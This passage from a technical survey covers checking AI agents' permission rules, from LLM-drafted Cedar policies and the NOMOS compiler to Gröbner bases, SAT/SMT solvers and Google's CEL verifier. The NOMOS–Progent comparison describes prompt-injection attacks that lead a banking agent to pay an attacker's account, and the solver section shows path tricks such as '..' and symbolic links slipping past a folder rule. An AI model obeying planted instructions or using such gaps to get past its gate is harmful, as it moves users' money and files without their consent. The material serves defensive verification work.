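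A longer list of hazards can easily produce rules that are too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. The policy had been expanded using STPA, a hazard analysis method. Software checked the translated rules for contradictions and for rules with no effect. The researchers then replayed recorded runs of the agent through the rules. On ordinary tasks with the benchmark's standard tools, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent had tried to write.

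Rules that made the agent's job impossible would also produce this result, which Mondl and colleagues present as evidence of broad coverage. One of the two rules that fired most often required confirmation before a write. A live agent might have asked for that confirmation after a refusal, but the replay can't show whether it would have. The team measured how much of the policy the rules covered and did not measure whether the agent could still do its work.

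### Faults in rules that a language model drafted

Yu and colleagues, who built the compiler NOMOS, give the most detailed account so far of what goes wrong when a model drafts the rules. NOMOS works in four passes. The first splits the written policy into clauses. The second uses a language model to propose rules for each clause, five times. The third checks and repairs each proposal without a language model, and a majority vote then drops proposals that appeared in too few of the five runs. The fourth writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, along with a record of every repair and rejection.

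The model can only write rules of the form "block when this condition holds", with conditions from the fixed list. An earlier version let it write rules more freely, and some of them blocked exactly the calls the policy permitted. This error disappeared under the restricted form, but a related one appeared later.

The third pass found these faults in the proposals for the simulated airline and a simulated shop:

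| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool and the compiler cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| The rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

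These percentages count some mistakes more than once because the five runs often proposed the same faulty rule. After the vote, once duplicates were merged, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

The worst fault came from a sentence in the retail policy that tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. Under that rule, the agent could never have authenticated a user or called any tool. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest.

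To see what each check contributed, Yu and colleagues froze a separate set of proposals and ran the third pass with different checks turned off. Every rule in the output could function with all the checks on, but 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not with all of them off. Turning off only the self-blocking check brought back the authentication deadlock.

Rules drafted by a stronger model still needed checking. When a frontier model drafted the airline rules, 6 of its 91 proposals referred to an argument that the tool didn't have. Another rule required authentication, but the airline has no tool for it, so the rule would have permanently blocked all 14 tools.

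### Replaying the rules over old conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. A phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. In the conversations where the agent completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to the tool that restores a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The sensible repair was therefore to remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it for the line-restoring tool.

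Replay is a form of testing, so it can miss faults that the recordings don't trigger. It flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations, and no airline or retail rule reached that threshold. Yet the airline rule against modifying basic economy flights also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. A floor such as "a basic economy customer can upgrade the cabin" would have exposed the error without any recordings, but someone would have had to think of it.

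### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so the gate's own rules did not determine its score. The agent ran on gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. On the airline tasks, the share of writes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). On the retail tasks, it fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582). Under the looser reading of the confirmation clause, the airline rate fell from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%.

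The airline agent made a third as many writes with the gate as without it, so part of the improvement came from acting less. Even so, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That rise could be chance, but its gains in succeeding on two, three or four attempts in a row were statistically significant. In retail, success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference easily explained by chance.

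Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. A check of the existing rules can't find a missing prohibition unless someone has written a ceiling for it.

Yu and colleagues also tested the approach on the four AgentDojo domains, using policies they wrote themselves. Without an attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 75.0% to 70.0% in travel, from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking and from 87.5% to 65.0% in office work, and it collapsed in the Slack workspace. The drops in travel and banking could be due to chance.

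### Rules from a policy or from a request

NOMOS derives its rules from a written policy, while Progent derives them from the user's request. Yu and colleagues compared the two on the AgentDojo banking tasks, using the same small model throughout.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
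| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". Neither request specifies the recipient's account, so rules based on them can't restrict payments to the intended recipient, and a payment to the attacker's account is allowed. The banking policy allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, however the user words the request. It also blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only in the bill.

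The comparison somewhat favours NOMOS because its developers ran it, wrote the banking policy and revised that policy once after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. Progent had to rely on a small model to write its rules, and Shi and colleagues report better results for Progent in their own tests. There were only 16 tasks, so the difference in tasks completed without an attack could be due to chance. NOMOS also did not stop every unwanted payment. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone the user already had dealings with, which the policy allows.

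### Which properties need a solver

Yu and colleagues argue that much of the complexity of similar systems is unnecessary for the faults they found. Their checks need only the proposed rule, the tools' declarations and the short lists that come with each condition. For example, the compiler repairs a self-blocking rule in milliseconds by removing any tools that can satisfy the rule's condition from the set the rule guards.

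The argument holds for faults that show up in names. The compiler treats each condition as a label, without analyzing its contents, so it can miss a conflict between a rule for amounts "below 500 dollars" and one for amounts "above 100 dollars" that occurs only where the two ranges overlap. It does flag rules that require contradictory statuses for the same tool, such as an order that must be both pending and delivered.

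Checks on conflicts, undecided cases, forbidden writes and floors, and comparisons between versions, must cover every combination of conditions. A table is enough for the shop's eight cases, but larger rule sets need a solver or algebra. Comparing rules in pairs finds duplicates, but finding a rule made redundant only by several others together requires checking every combination.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves the correctness of five solver-based checks for Cedar: whether a rule set denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never allow the same request. Most of the seven properties reduce to one of these checks. "No looser", for instance, means that the old rules allow everything the new ones do. A demonstration tool ran such checks on eight example applications and found redundant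 or overshadowed rules in three. The solver typically took less than 40 milliseconds per query, though none of the applications had more than 15 policies.

A name check is not enough to detect self-blocking when several rules are involved. One rule may block the tool that satisfies a second rule, while the second blocks the tool that satisfies the first. Each rule passes the check alone, but together they stop the agent. Yu and colleagues constructed such a pair, and their gate loaded it without reporting a problem. Finding these loops requires following the links between rules. CHECK, a Lockheed program from the 1980s, did this for expert systems by recording which rules' conclusions fed other rules' conditions and searching those links for cycles.

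## Checking the rules as polynomial equations

Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases, so the shop's table of eight soon becomes too long to check by hand. An alternative is to turn each rule into a polynomial. Multiplying and adding the polynomials can then reveal a conflict or prove a property, and anyone can check the working. Roanes-Lozano, Laita and colleagues survey their work on this method, which goes back to the early 1990s, in *An algebraic approach to rule based expert systems* (2010).

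### Logic as arithmetic with 0 and 1

The two-element field contains only the numbers 0 and 1, which here stand for false and true. The usual laws of arithmetic apply, except that 1 + 1 = 0. Since x + x = 0, any term that appears twice in a sum cancels out. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, every variable satisfies x² = x, so no exponents are needed.

| Logic | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not x | 1 + x |
| x and y | xy |
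| x or y | x + y + xy |
| if x then y | 1 + x + xy |

The term xy in the third row makes the polynomial equal 1 when x and y are both true, because 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The fourth row is the polynomial for "not x, or y", which means the same as "if x then y".

Every yes-or-no function of the conditions has exactly one polynomial of this kind, as Brickenstein, Dreyer and colleagues (2008) show in *New developments in the theory of Gröbner bases*. This makes it easy to compare two versions of a rule set, because they are equivalent exactly when their polynomials add to 0. Under forbid-overrides, the shop's original rules allow a call when 1 + w + wcm equals 1. With the extra permit for confirmed writes, the polynomial becomes 1 + w + wc. The sum of the two is wc + wcm, or wc(1 + m), which equals 1 exactly where the versions disagree, on writes that the customer has confirmed but no manager has approved.

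### Each rule as an equation

If a rule holds, its negation is false, so the polynomial of the negation equals 0. The negation of "if x then y" is "x and not y", or x(1 + y). The shop's three rules therefore become three equations:

- R1: w(1 + c)a = 0
- R2: m(1 + a) = 0
- R3: (1 + w)(1 + a) = 0

Each left-hand side equals 1 exactly when its rule is broken. For R1, this happens when the call is a write, the customer has not confirmed it and the gate allows it. Together, the equations require all three rules to hold. A separate equation later adds the gate's precedence.

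### What follows from the rules

If two polynomials equal 0, so does their sum, and so does either of them multiplied by any polynomial. An ideal is the set of all polynomials that these two steps can produce from a starting set. In *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs*, Kaufmann and Berthomieu (2024) compare the starting polynomials to axioms and the ideal to everything derivable from them.

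Roanes-Lozano and colleagues give two theorems that connect ideals with logic:

- A formula follows from the rules exactly when the polynomial of its negation lies in the rules' ideal.
- The rules and a set of given facts are inconsistent exactly when their ideal contains 1.

The second theorem is easy to interpret, since an ideal that contains 1 allows someone to derive 1 = 0.

Half of the first theorem is also easy. Let g be the polynomial of a property's negation, which equals 1 when the property fails. Every polynomial in the ideal equals 0 whenever all the rules hold, so if g is in the ideal, the property can't fail. The other half guarantees that if a property follows from the rules, its g is in the ideal. For yes-or-no logic this has a short proof. Joining the rules' polynomials with "or" gives a polynomial s that equals 1 when at least one rule is broken. This s is in the ideal because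 "or" uses only addition and multiplication. If the property follows from the rules, g can equal 1 only where s does, so g and gs have the same value in every case and must be the same polynomial. Since gs is a multiple of s, g is in the ideal.

### Deriving the conflict

To find the conflict between R1 and R2, multiply R1's polynomial by m and R2's by w(1 + c), and add the results:

m · w(1 + c)a + w(1 + c) · m(1 + a) = mw(1 + c)(a + 1 + a) = mw(1 + c)

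The decision a cancels out, leaving an equation in the conditions alone, mw(1 + c) = 0. The left-hand side equals 1 only for an approved but unconfirmed write, which is the conflict case from the table.

The same calculation works for any forbid and permit. A forbid with condition F gives the polynomial Fa, and a permit with condition P gives P(1 + a). P times the first plus F times the second is PF, so the two rules conflict exactly when PF is not 0. If P joins the conditions of all the permits with "or", and F does the same for the forbids, PF is 1 in every case where the rule set has a conflict. Similarly, (1 + P)(1 + F) is 1 in every undecided case. For the shop, this second product simplifies to wc(1 + m), the confirmed write that no manager has approved.

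R1, R2 and R3 can all be true together, so testing whether their ideal contains 1 would miss this conflict. Adding the facts of the conflict case (1 + w = 0, c = 0 and 1 + m = 0) puts 1 in the ideal, because mw(1 + c) then equals 1. Roanes-Lozano and colleagues call a system inconsistent if at least one acceptable set of facts has this effect. Trying each set separately would mean going through the table again, whereas PF covers them all.

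Some conflicts are harmless because the facts that cause them never occur together. The survey accounts for these with integrity constraints, such as a medical system's statement that a patient can't be both a man and pregnant. If the shop's approval screen showed managers only refunds that customers had already confirmed, mw(1 + c) = 0 would always hold in the shop, and the conflict could never arise. If the facts can occur together, someone has to change a rule.

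### Repairing R2 and proving a property

Suppose the shop decides that a manager's approval can't replace the customer's confirmation. It rewrites R2 so that the gate allows a call if a manager has approved it and it is not an unconfirmed write. The new polynomial is

m(1 + w(1 + c))(1 + a).

We check for a conflict with R1 by multiplying the two rules' conditions, m(1 + w(1 + c)) and w(1 + c). The product contains w(1 + c) multiplied by 1 + w(1 + c), and x(1 + x) = x + x = 0 for any x, so the conflict polynomial is 0. R3 doesn't conflict with R1 either, because (1 + w)w = 0.

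The shop may also want to prove that the gate allows every call that the customer has confirmed and a manager has approved. This property fails when cm(1 + a) equals 1, so the proof has to show that cm(1 + a) is in the ideal. Multiplying the repaired polynomial by c is enough:

c · m(1 + w(1 + c))(1 + a) = m(1 + a)(c + cw(1 + c)) = cm(1 + a)

The last step uses c(1 + c) = 0.

The factor c is a certificate, a record that lets someone else check the proof. An auditor can multiply by c and compare the result with cm(1 + a), without having to trust the software that found c. The certificate for the original conflict was the pair of multipliers m and w(1 + c). A longer proof has a multiplier for each rule it uses, and the multipliers can be large polynomials.

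This certificate uses only R2, so it stays valid when someone adds more rules. According to *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026), most access control tools need a complete policy and must repeat the check after every extension. The paper develops a logic in which proved properties still hold after the policy is extended.

After a rule is added, an equation can still follow from the rules but no longer match what the gate does. If the shop later forbids refunds to frozen accounts, cm(1 + a) = 0 still follows from the rules as statements, but a gate with forbid-overrides would deny a confirmed and approved refund to a frozen account. The new forbid conflicts with R2, so the shop has to repeat the conflict check after each addition.

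### How software finds the multipliers

The multipliers above were easy to guess, but for larger rule sets, software uses a kind of long division to decide whether a polynomial is in an ideal. It first fixes an order for the terms, which gives each polynomial a leading term. It then divides the polynomial being tested by the rules' polynomials until none of their leading terms divides any remaining term. The remainder is called the normal form.

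This division is unreliable with an arbitrary starting set. The conflict polynomial expands to wcm + wm. If terms containing a come first, the leading terms of R1, R2 and R3 are awc, am and aw. None of these divides wcm or wm, so the division can't start, although the polynomial is in the ideal. A Gröbner basis is a set of polynomials that generates the same ideal and always gives a unique remainder, which is 0 exactly when the polynomial being divided is in the ideal.

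Bruno Buchberger found an algorithm for computing such a basis in the 1960s. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take two polynomials from the set and multiply each by the smallest term that makes their leading terms equal.
2. Subtract one from the other, so that the leading terms cancel. (With only 0 and 1, subtracting is the same as adding.)
3. Divide the result by the polynomials in the set.
4. If the remainder is not 0, add it to the set.
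5. Repeat until every pair gives a remainder of 0.

R1 expands to awc + aw and the original R2 to am + m. To make the leading terms equal, the algorithm multiplies R1 by m and R2 by wc. Adding the results gives awm + wcm. It then uses R2 to replace am with m, which turns awm into wm and leaves the remainder wm + wcm. This is the conflict polynomial, and the algorithm found it without anyone guessing the multipliers.

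R1 and R3 give another new polynomial, (1 + c)(1 + w + a). It means that for an unconfirmed call the gate must allow reads and deny writes. The finished basis, apart from the equations x² = x, is:

- (1 + w)(1 + a)
- m(1 + a)
- (1 + c)(1 + w + a)
- mw(1 + c)

R1 is not in the basis because it is a multiple of the third polynomial. Since a comes first in the order, any conflict among the rules produces a basis polynomial without a, and only the last polynomial here has no a.

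The basis can also show that a property does not hold. The property "The gate allows every confirmed write" fails when wc(1 + a) equals 1. Dividing this polynomial by the basis leaves the nonzero remainder 1 + a + w + wc, so the property does not follow from the rules. Among the cases that satisfy the rules, the remainder equals 1 only for the counterexample, a confirmed write that no manager has approved and that the gate denies.

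To check the gate that will run, the shop can replace the three rules with one equation for the decision. Under forbid-overrides, the original rules give a = 1 + w + wcm, so division only requires substituting the right-hand side for a. The property to check is that no unconfirmed write goes through, and it fails when w(1 + c)a equals 1. After the substitution, the expression becomes wcm(1 + c), which is 0, so the property holds.

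Engineers check computer chips in a similar way. In the circuits that Kaufmann and Berthomieu study, an equation defines each component's output from its inputs. With a suitable order, these equations already form a Gröbner basis, so Buchberger's algorithm is unnecessary. But substitution can make the polynomials grow. For circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers, Kaufmann and Berthomieu cite a study in which the intermediate results could have more than a million terms.

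### Finding the missing fact

When a gate refuses a call, the agent or its user may want to know what would change the decision. Roanes-Lozano and colleagues show how to find this out with one Gröbner basis. They start with the polynomials for the rules and the known facts, add the assumption that the desired conclusion is false, and compute the reduced basis, a simplified form that is unique for a given monomial order. A further fact would lead to the conclusion exactly when its polynomial is one of the polynomials in the basis.

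Under the repaired rules, knowing that the call is a write and that the customer has confirmed it doesn't settle whether the gate must allow it. To find the missing fact, we assume the gate doesn't allow the call, so a = 0. With w = 1 and c = 1, R1 and R3 reduce to 0 and R2 reduces to m. So m is in the basis, and the missing fact is a manager's approval.

If the shop knows only that the call is a write, R2 reduces to cm instead. The basis contains neither c nor m by itself, so no single fact is enough, but the product shows that confirmation and approval together would be enough.

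A gate could use this to tell an agent why it refused a call and what to ask for. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate with a similar feature, though it finds the repair by search. In the paper's example, the gate allows the agent's repeated call after the customer confirms on a trusted screen.

### When a condition is unknown

The method also works with more than two truth values, as long as their number is prime. With three, 0 is false, 1 is unknown and 2 is true. Arithmetic is modulo 3, and x³ = x replaces x² = x. The connectives need longer polynomials, but the theorem about what follows from the rules stays the same.

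The survey describes two versions of three-valued logic. In Kleene's, the third value means that a statement is true or false but nobody knows which yet. In Łukasiewicz's, it means that the statement itself is indeterminate. Kleene's seems the better fit for an agent that hasn't looked up an order yet.

Both versions have a "necessarily" operator, the polynomial x² + 2x, which turns unknown into false, and a "possibly" operator, 2x², which turns unknown into true. The shop can use these to make a missing record block a call. For example, it can block writes unless the customer has necessarily confirmed them, and block refunds to accounts that are possibly frozen.

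A third truth value makes inconsistency harder to define. In Kleene's logic, "the gate allows the call and does not allow it" is never true, but it is unknown when "the gate allows the call" is unknown. Roanes-Lozano and colleagues therefore distinguish rules and facts whose conjunction is always false from those whose conjunction is never true but can be unknown. Even in the second case, every property follows from the rules. Checking whether the ideal contains 1 detects both cases.

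### How large the calculation can get

In general, the worst-case time for computing a Gröbner basis is doubly exponential in the number of variables. The equations x² = x help, because n variables then allow only 2ⁿ different terms. But the basis can still be enormous, as van Hoeij (2015) proved with a simple example in *Gröbner basis in Boolean rings is not polynomial-space*.

The example could describe 20 departments with two managers each. Each department has three conditions: the first manager has signed, the second has signed, and at least one of them has signed. The only rule is that at least one department has no signature. Writing this down takes 81 short polynomials, including those for x² = x. If the order ranks terms by their number of variables, any Gröbner basis has at least 3²⁰ + 120 polynomials, or about 3.5 billion. Van Hoeij notes that deciding whether one polynomial is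 in such an ideal takes far less memory than writing out the basis, though it may still take a very long time.

Brickenstein and colleagues avoid some of the growth by storing polynomials as decision diagrams. They split a polynomial into the terms that contain x₁ and the terms that don't, then split each part in the same way for x₂ and the other variables. Each split becomes a node with two arrows, and identical parts of the diagram are stored once. For example, suppose a rule requires that none of 30 warning flags is set. Its condition is (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₃₀), which has more than a billion terms when multiplied out. The diagram needs only 30 nodes, because the two parts after each split are identical once the split variable is factored out.

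Their software adds and multiplies the diagrams directly and reuses earlier results. But the size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of the variables, and some polynomials have no small diagram in any order.

This method handles amounts of money poorly. *A novel way to build expert systems with infinite-valued attributes* (Hernando, Galán-García and Aguilera-Venegas, 2024) extends the method to variables with infinitely many possible values, but only for rules about whether two values are equal. The equations can't express "greater than", so they can't express a refund limit.

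If amounts have a maximum, the shop can write them in binary and treat each digit as a yes-or-no variable. Whole-dollar amounts up to 8,191 take 13 digits. An amount is less than 512 dollars when its top four digits are 0, which can be written as a short polynomial, but a limit of 500 dollars needs a longer one. The shop could instead treat "the amount is within the limit" as a single condition, but the check would then miss a rule that says "below 500" where the policy allows exactly 500.

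### Earlier uses in railways and medicine

Hernando and colleagues demonstrate their method on a railway interlocking, the system that prevents trains from colliding. Their example station has 11 sections of track and three trains. For each section i, a variable xᵢ gives the number of a train that can reach it. For each pair of neighbouring sections i and j, another variable e equals 1 if the signals and switches let a train pass from i to j. If they do, a train that can reach i can also reach j. This rule becomes the equation e · xᵢ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) = 0, this time in ordinary arithmetic.

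In the situation they describe, train 2 can travel from section 10 through sections 11 and 6 to section 7, and train 3 can enter section 7 from section 8. The equations therefore give both x₇ − 2 = 0 and x₇ − 3 = 0. Subtracting the second polynomial from the first leaves 1, so the ideal contains 1 and the situation is dangerous.

This inconsistency is a warning about the trains, whereas an inconsistency in the shop's rules is a fault in the rules. The railway program also checks one arrangement of trains and signals at a time, so it is closer to a gate's run-time decision than to a proof about every case. Hernando and colleagues say that nobody has certified computer algebra systems for safety-critical use, and they suggest using theirs for simulations.

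The medical example is closer to what the shop needs. Roanes-Lozano and colleagues report applying the method to a system about coronary surgery techniques and finding a situation that could lead to an inconsistency, which the panel of experts behind the rules had not considered. The survey covers this in one sentence, with no details of how serious the problem was.

### Proving that one action met the policy

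Polynomials can also help an agent prove to another system that an action complies with a policy, as Gabbay (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*. Software translates the policy into polynomial equations, and the agent attaches to its action a short cryptographic proof that it knows values satisfying them. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails. It doesn't need to trust the agent, repeat its calculations or see its private data.

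Gabbay's translation uses 0 for true and positive numbers for false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. If a payment must go to the account on the invoice and match the amount due, the policy becomes a sum of two squares, which is 0 only if the account and the amount both match.

Polynomials suit cryptographic proofs because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. If the two sides of an equation match at a point chosen at random from a huge range, they are almost certainly the same polynomial. The receiving system can therefore verify a long calculation by checking a few values.

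Gabbay reports no measurements. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), an earlier and similar proposal, used simulated proving times. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), Gopalakrishna built and timed a working system for simple conditions. In the main example, a trading agent proves to a risk agent that a client's order is within a limit, without revealing the amount.

The trading agent sends a commitment, which fixes the order amount but hides it. Anyone can use it to calculate a commitment to the limit minus the amount. The agent then proves that this difference is a non-negative 32-bit number, which it could not feasibly do for an order above the limit. Producing the proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0 millisecond. The proof was 608 bytes long and tied to that order, so the agent couldn't reuse it for another.

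Each of these proofs covers one action, whereas the certificate c for the shop's rules covers every call. The proofs also don't check the policy itself, so a refund can provably comply with a bad rule. Gopalakrishna points out that the proof concerns the amount the agent committed to, which may differ from the amount in the company's records. Gopalakrishna addresses this by adding evidence from secure hardware that a known program read the amount, but the tests so far have used only a mock-up of the authority that would vouch for the hardware.

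### How far the method has reached agents

Nobody seems to have published a system yet that checks an AI agent's permission rules with Gröbner bases. LEANGUARD proves properties of its rules in Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Yu and colleagues use set operations on the names of tools and arguments, and the checks for Cedar use solvers. For access control more generally, Gheorghiu lists tools based on solvers, decision diagrams and logic programming.

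The closest use of polynomials for agents is in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google. They translate "and" into xy and "or" into x + y − xy, but use ordinary arithmetic to bound the probability that an agent breaks a policy.

In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent uses a tool that fails 10% of the time to redact a file that has a 90% chance of being sensitive. It merges the result with a file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive and sends it to an outsider. If these chances were independent, the probability of a leak would be 27.2%. But the tool may fail only on sensitive files, and in the worst case the probability is 30%. The researchers calculate such bounds with an optimisation method while the agent runs. They assess one run at a time and don't prove anything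 about the rules across all possible runs.

The case for using Gröbner bases on agents' rules therefore rests on the mathematics, on older expert systems and on circuit checking. The mathematics applies to agents because the theorems hold for any rules with yes-or-no conditions, no matter who or what proposes the calls. It is less certain that the method is practical for agents, because nobody appears to have published timings for a typical rule set, which might have a few dozen conditions.

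## Using SAT and SMT solvers for amounts, text and file paths

The polynomial method can handle a refund limit only if someone first breaks the amount into binary digits. Commercial tools for checking agents' rules mostly use solvers instead. A SAT solver takes a formula made of yes-or-no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, text and other kinds of data.

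### Asking for a counterexample

A check with a solver has three steps:

1. Write the gate's decision as a formula.
2. Add the negation of the property.
3. Run the solver to look for values that make the whole formula true.

If the solver finds values that violate the property, they are a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds for every case in the model. It may also run out of time or return "unknown", which proves nothing either way.

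Suppose the shop has added its permit for confirmed writes, so the gate's rule is a = ¬w ∨ c. The negation of "no unconfirmed write goes through" is w ∧ ¬c ∧ a. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", because a requires w to be false or c to be true, and the negation rules out both. The negation of "every write needs a manager's approval" is w ∧ ¬m ∧ a, which has a solution in which the customer has confirmed the write but no manager has approved it.

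The shop can check other properties by changing only the formula. It looks for conflicts by searching for a case where a permit rule and a forbid rule both match. It checks that a revision is no looser by searching for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones deny.

### How a SAT solver learns from dead ends

SAT solvers usually work with clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or". The shop's original three rules become:

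- R1: ¬w ∨ c ∨ ¬a
- R2: ¬m ∨ a
- R3: w ∨ a

Every clause must be true, so if all but one of its statements are false, the solver sets the last one to true without guessing. For an approved but unconfirmed write, only ¬a is left in R1 and only a is left in R2, which is a contradiction. Combining the two clauses and dropping a gives ¬w ∨ c ∨ ¬m, which is equivalent to the equation mw(1 + c) = 0.

When the solver can deduce nothing more, it guesses a value for a condition and continues. Suppose the rules have 30 conditions and the shop is searching for an allowed refund that breaks some property. The gate allows a refund to a frozen account only with a manager's approval, but the approval system never lets managers approve refunds to frozen accounts. The solver might guess values for a dozen other conditions before it guesses that the account is frozen. The gate's clause then forces the approval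 to be true, while the approval system's clause forces it to be false.

The solver traces this contradiction back to its causes. The dozen earlier guesses did not contribute to it, so the solver can record, as a new clause, that the gate never allows a refund to a frozen account. It then undoes all its guesses, because the new clause already establishes that the account is not frozen. This removes 2²⁹ cases, about 537 million, from the search. A program checking a table row by row would reach the same contradiction in each of those cases.

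If the solver derives a contradiction that depends on no guesses, the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver's list of learned clauses can serve as a certificate, because a much simpler program can confirm that each clause follows from the earlier ones. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, but it rarely comes close to that for a rule set of a few pages.

### Adding arithmetic: a refund limit

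A tutorial from AWS contains a Cedar rule that lets a user called refund-agent issue refunds when the amount is below 500 dollars. If u means that the user is refund-agent, the rule becomes

a = u ∧ (amount < 500).

Suppose the shop wants this user to be able to refund any amount up to and including 500 dollars. The negation of this property is u ∧ (amount ≤ 500) ∧ ¬a.

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with separate procedures for arithmetic, text and so on. The SAT solver treats each comparison as a yes-or-no variable, regardless of its meaning. Since u is true and a is false, "amount < 500" has to be false. The arithmetic procedure then looks for a number that is at most 500 and not below 500, and finds 500. This is the same mistake as in John's rule, but the solver found the amount without anyone having to think of trying it.

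Changing the rule to "amount ≤ 500" fixes it. The shop can then check that the gate never allows a refund above, say, 1,000 dollars. The SAT solver initially accepts a call where "amount ≤ 500" and "amount > 1,000" are both true, because it treats them as two unrelated variables. The arithmetic procedure rejects the combination, and the solver adds a clause that excludes it. Nothing else satisfies the formula, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", a result that covers every possible amount.

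The shop would find another gap in the rule if it checked whether every allowed refund is above zero. Cedar's whole numbers can be negative, and −50 is less than 500, so the gate would allow a refund of −50 dollars unless something else prevents it. Depending on how the refund tool works, the call might fail or charge the customer 50 dollars. Testing the rule with amounts such as 80, 499 and 8,000 would not reveal this gap.

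### Restricting writes to one folder

The shop's agent may also save reports, but only in the folder /shop/reports. A first version of the rule allows any write whose path begins with "/shop/reports". The property to check is that every allowed path begins with "/shop/reports/", including the final slash. The solver looks for a path that begins with "/shop/reports" but not with "/shop/reports/", and "/shop/reports-private/pay.csv" is a solution. Adding the slash to the rule makes the query unsatisfiable.

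The agent can still write outside the folder. The path "/shop/reports/../payroll.csv" begins with the right text, but operating systems treat ".." as the folder above, so the write goes to /shop/payroll.csv. The solver's proof about the path's text was correct, but it didn't cover which file the agent would write to, which is what matters to the shop.

A ban on ".." would not be enough. A file system can contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to a file somewhere else. If /shop/reports/latest.csv is a link to the payroll file, the path doesn't show this, and an agent that can run commands may be able to create such a link itself. A relative path such as "pay.csv" also refers to different files depending on the folder the program is running in.

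The problem shows up when the model has two variables, p for the text in the call and r for the file's real location. The rule checks p, but the property is about r, and nothing in the formula connects the two. The solver can therefore return p = "/shop/reports/a.csv" and r = "/shop/payroll.csv" as a counterexample.

The gate therefore has to resolve the path first, by following any links and removing every ".." to find the file's real location. The rule should then read r. With that change the proof succeeds, assuming the tool writes to the location that the gate resolved. If the file doesn't exist yet, the gate can resolve the folder that will contain it and add the file name.

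### Google's checker for CEL

In August 2026, Google released a verification framework for its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions and policies. The framework relies on Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that Google released it because agents now write and rewrite policies, and an agent may produce a policy that fits the existing tests but fails on other inputs. The announcement works through three examples.

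The first is a rewriting mistake. The original rule allows port 80 or port 443 (numbered channels for network traffic) only in production. An agent shortens it to "production and port 80, or port 443". CEL applies "and" before "or", so the new version also allows port 443 outside production. The framework compares the two versions and returns that case. It accepts the rewrite once someone adds the missing brackets.

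In the second example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port up to 80 or a port above 1024. The framework finds port 81, which violates the assumption. A solver usually returns only one counterexample, but all 944 ports from 81 to 1024 violate it. Adding an exception for port 81 would leave the other 943, so it is important to run the check again after each repair.

The third example is closest to an agent's gate. A policy decides which programs may run on a company's servers by applying the first condition that matches. It is supposed to require approval or an administrator, but its first condition admits any privileged program in production, so the approval condition is never checked for those programs. The property states that the policy must refuse any request with neither approval nor an administrator. Google's tool returns a counterexample, a privileged production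 request with no approval and an empty list of user groups.

Contradictory assumptions let any property pass, just as contradictory rules do. The policy's author should therefore first run the solver on the assumptions alone to confirm that they have at least one solution.

CEL policies can also call functions that a company has written, and the solver may have no information about what those functions do. If a possible fault depends on one of them, the framework reports "Inconclusive" instead of a violation. According to Google, every violation the framework reports is therefore real, and a false alarm won't stop a software release. For a gate in front of a payment system, it seems safer to treat "Inconclusive" as a failure until a person has looked at it, since the fault may be real.

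The framework also limits how deeply it examines nested data, such as lists that contain lists. Users can raise this limit, but checks then take longer. Google describes the results as certain across infinitely many inputs. That description fits ports and other plain values, but for nested data, a positive answer may cover only inputs up to the chosen depth. Google's announcement doesn't include running times or the verdict the tool gives beyond that depth.

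### Zelkova and access to cloud storage

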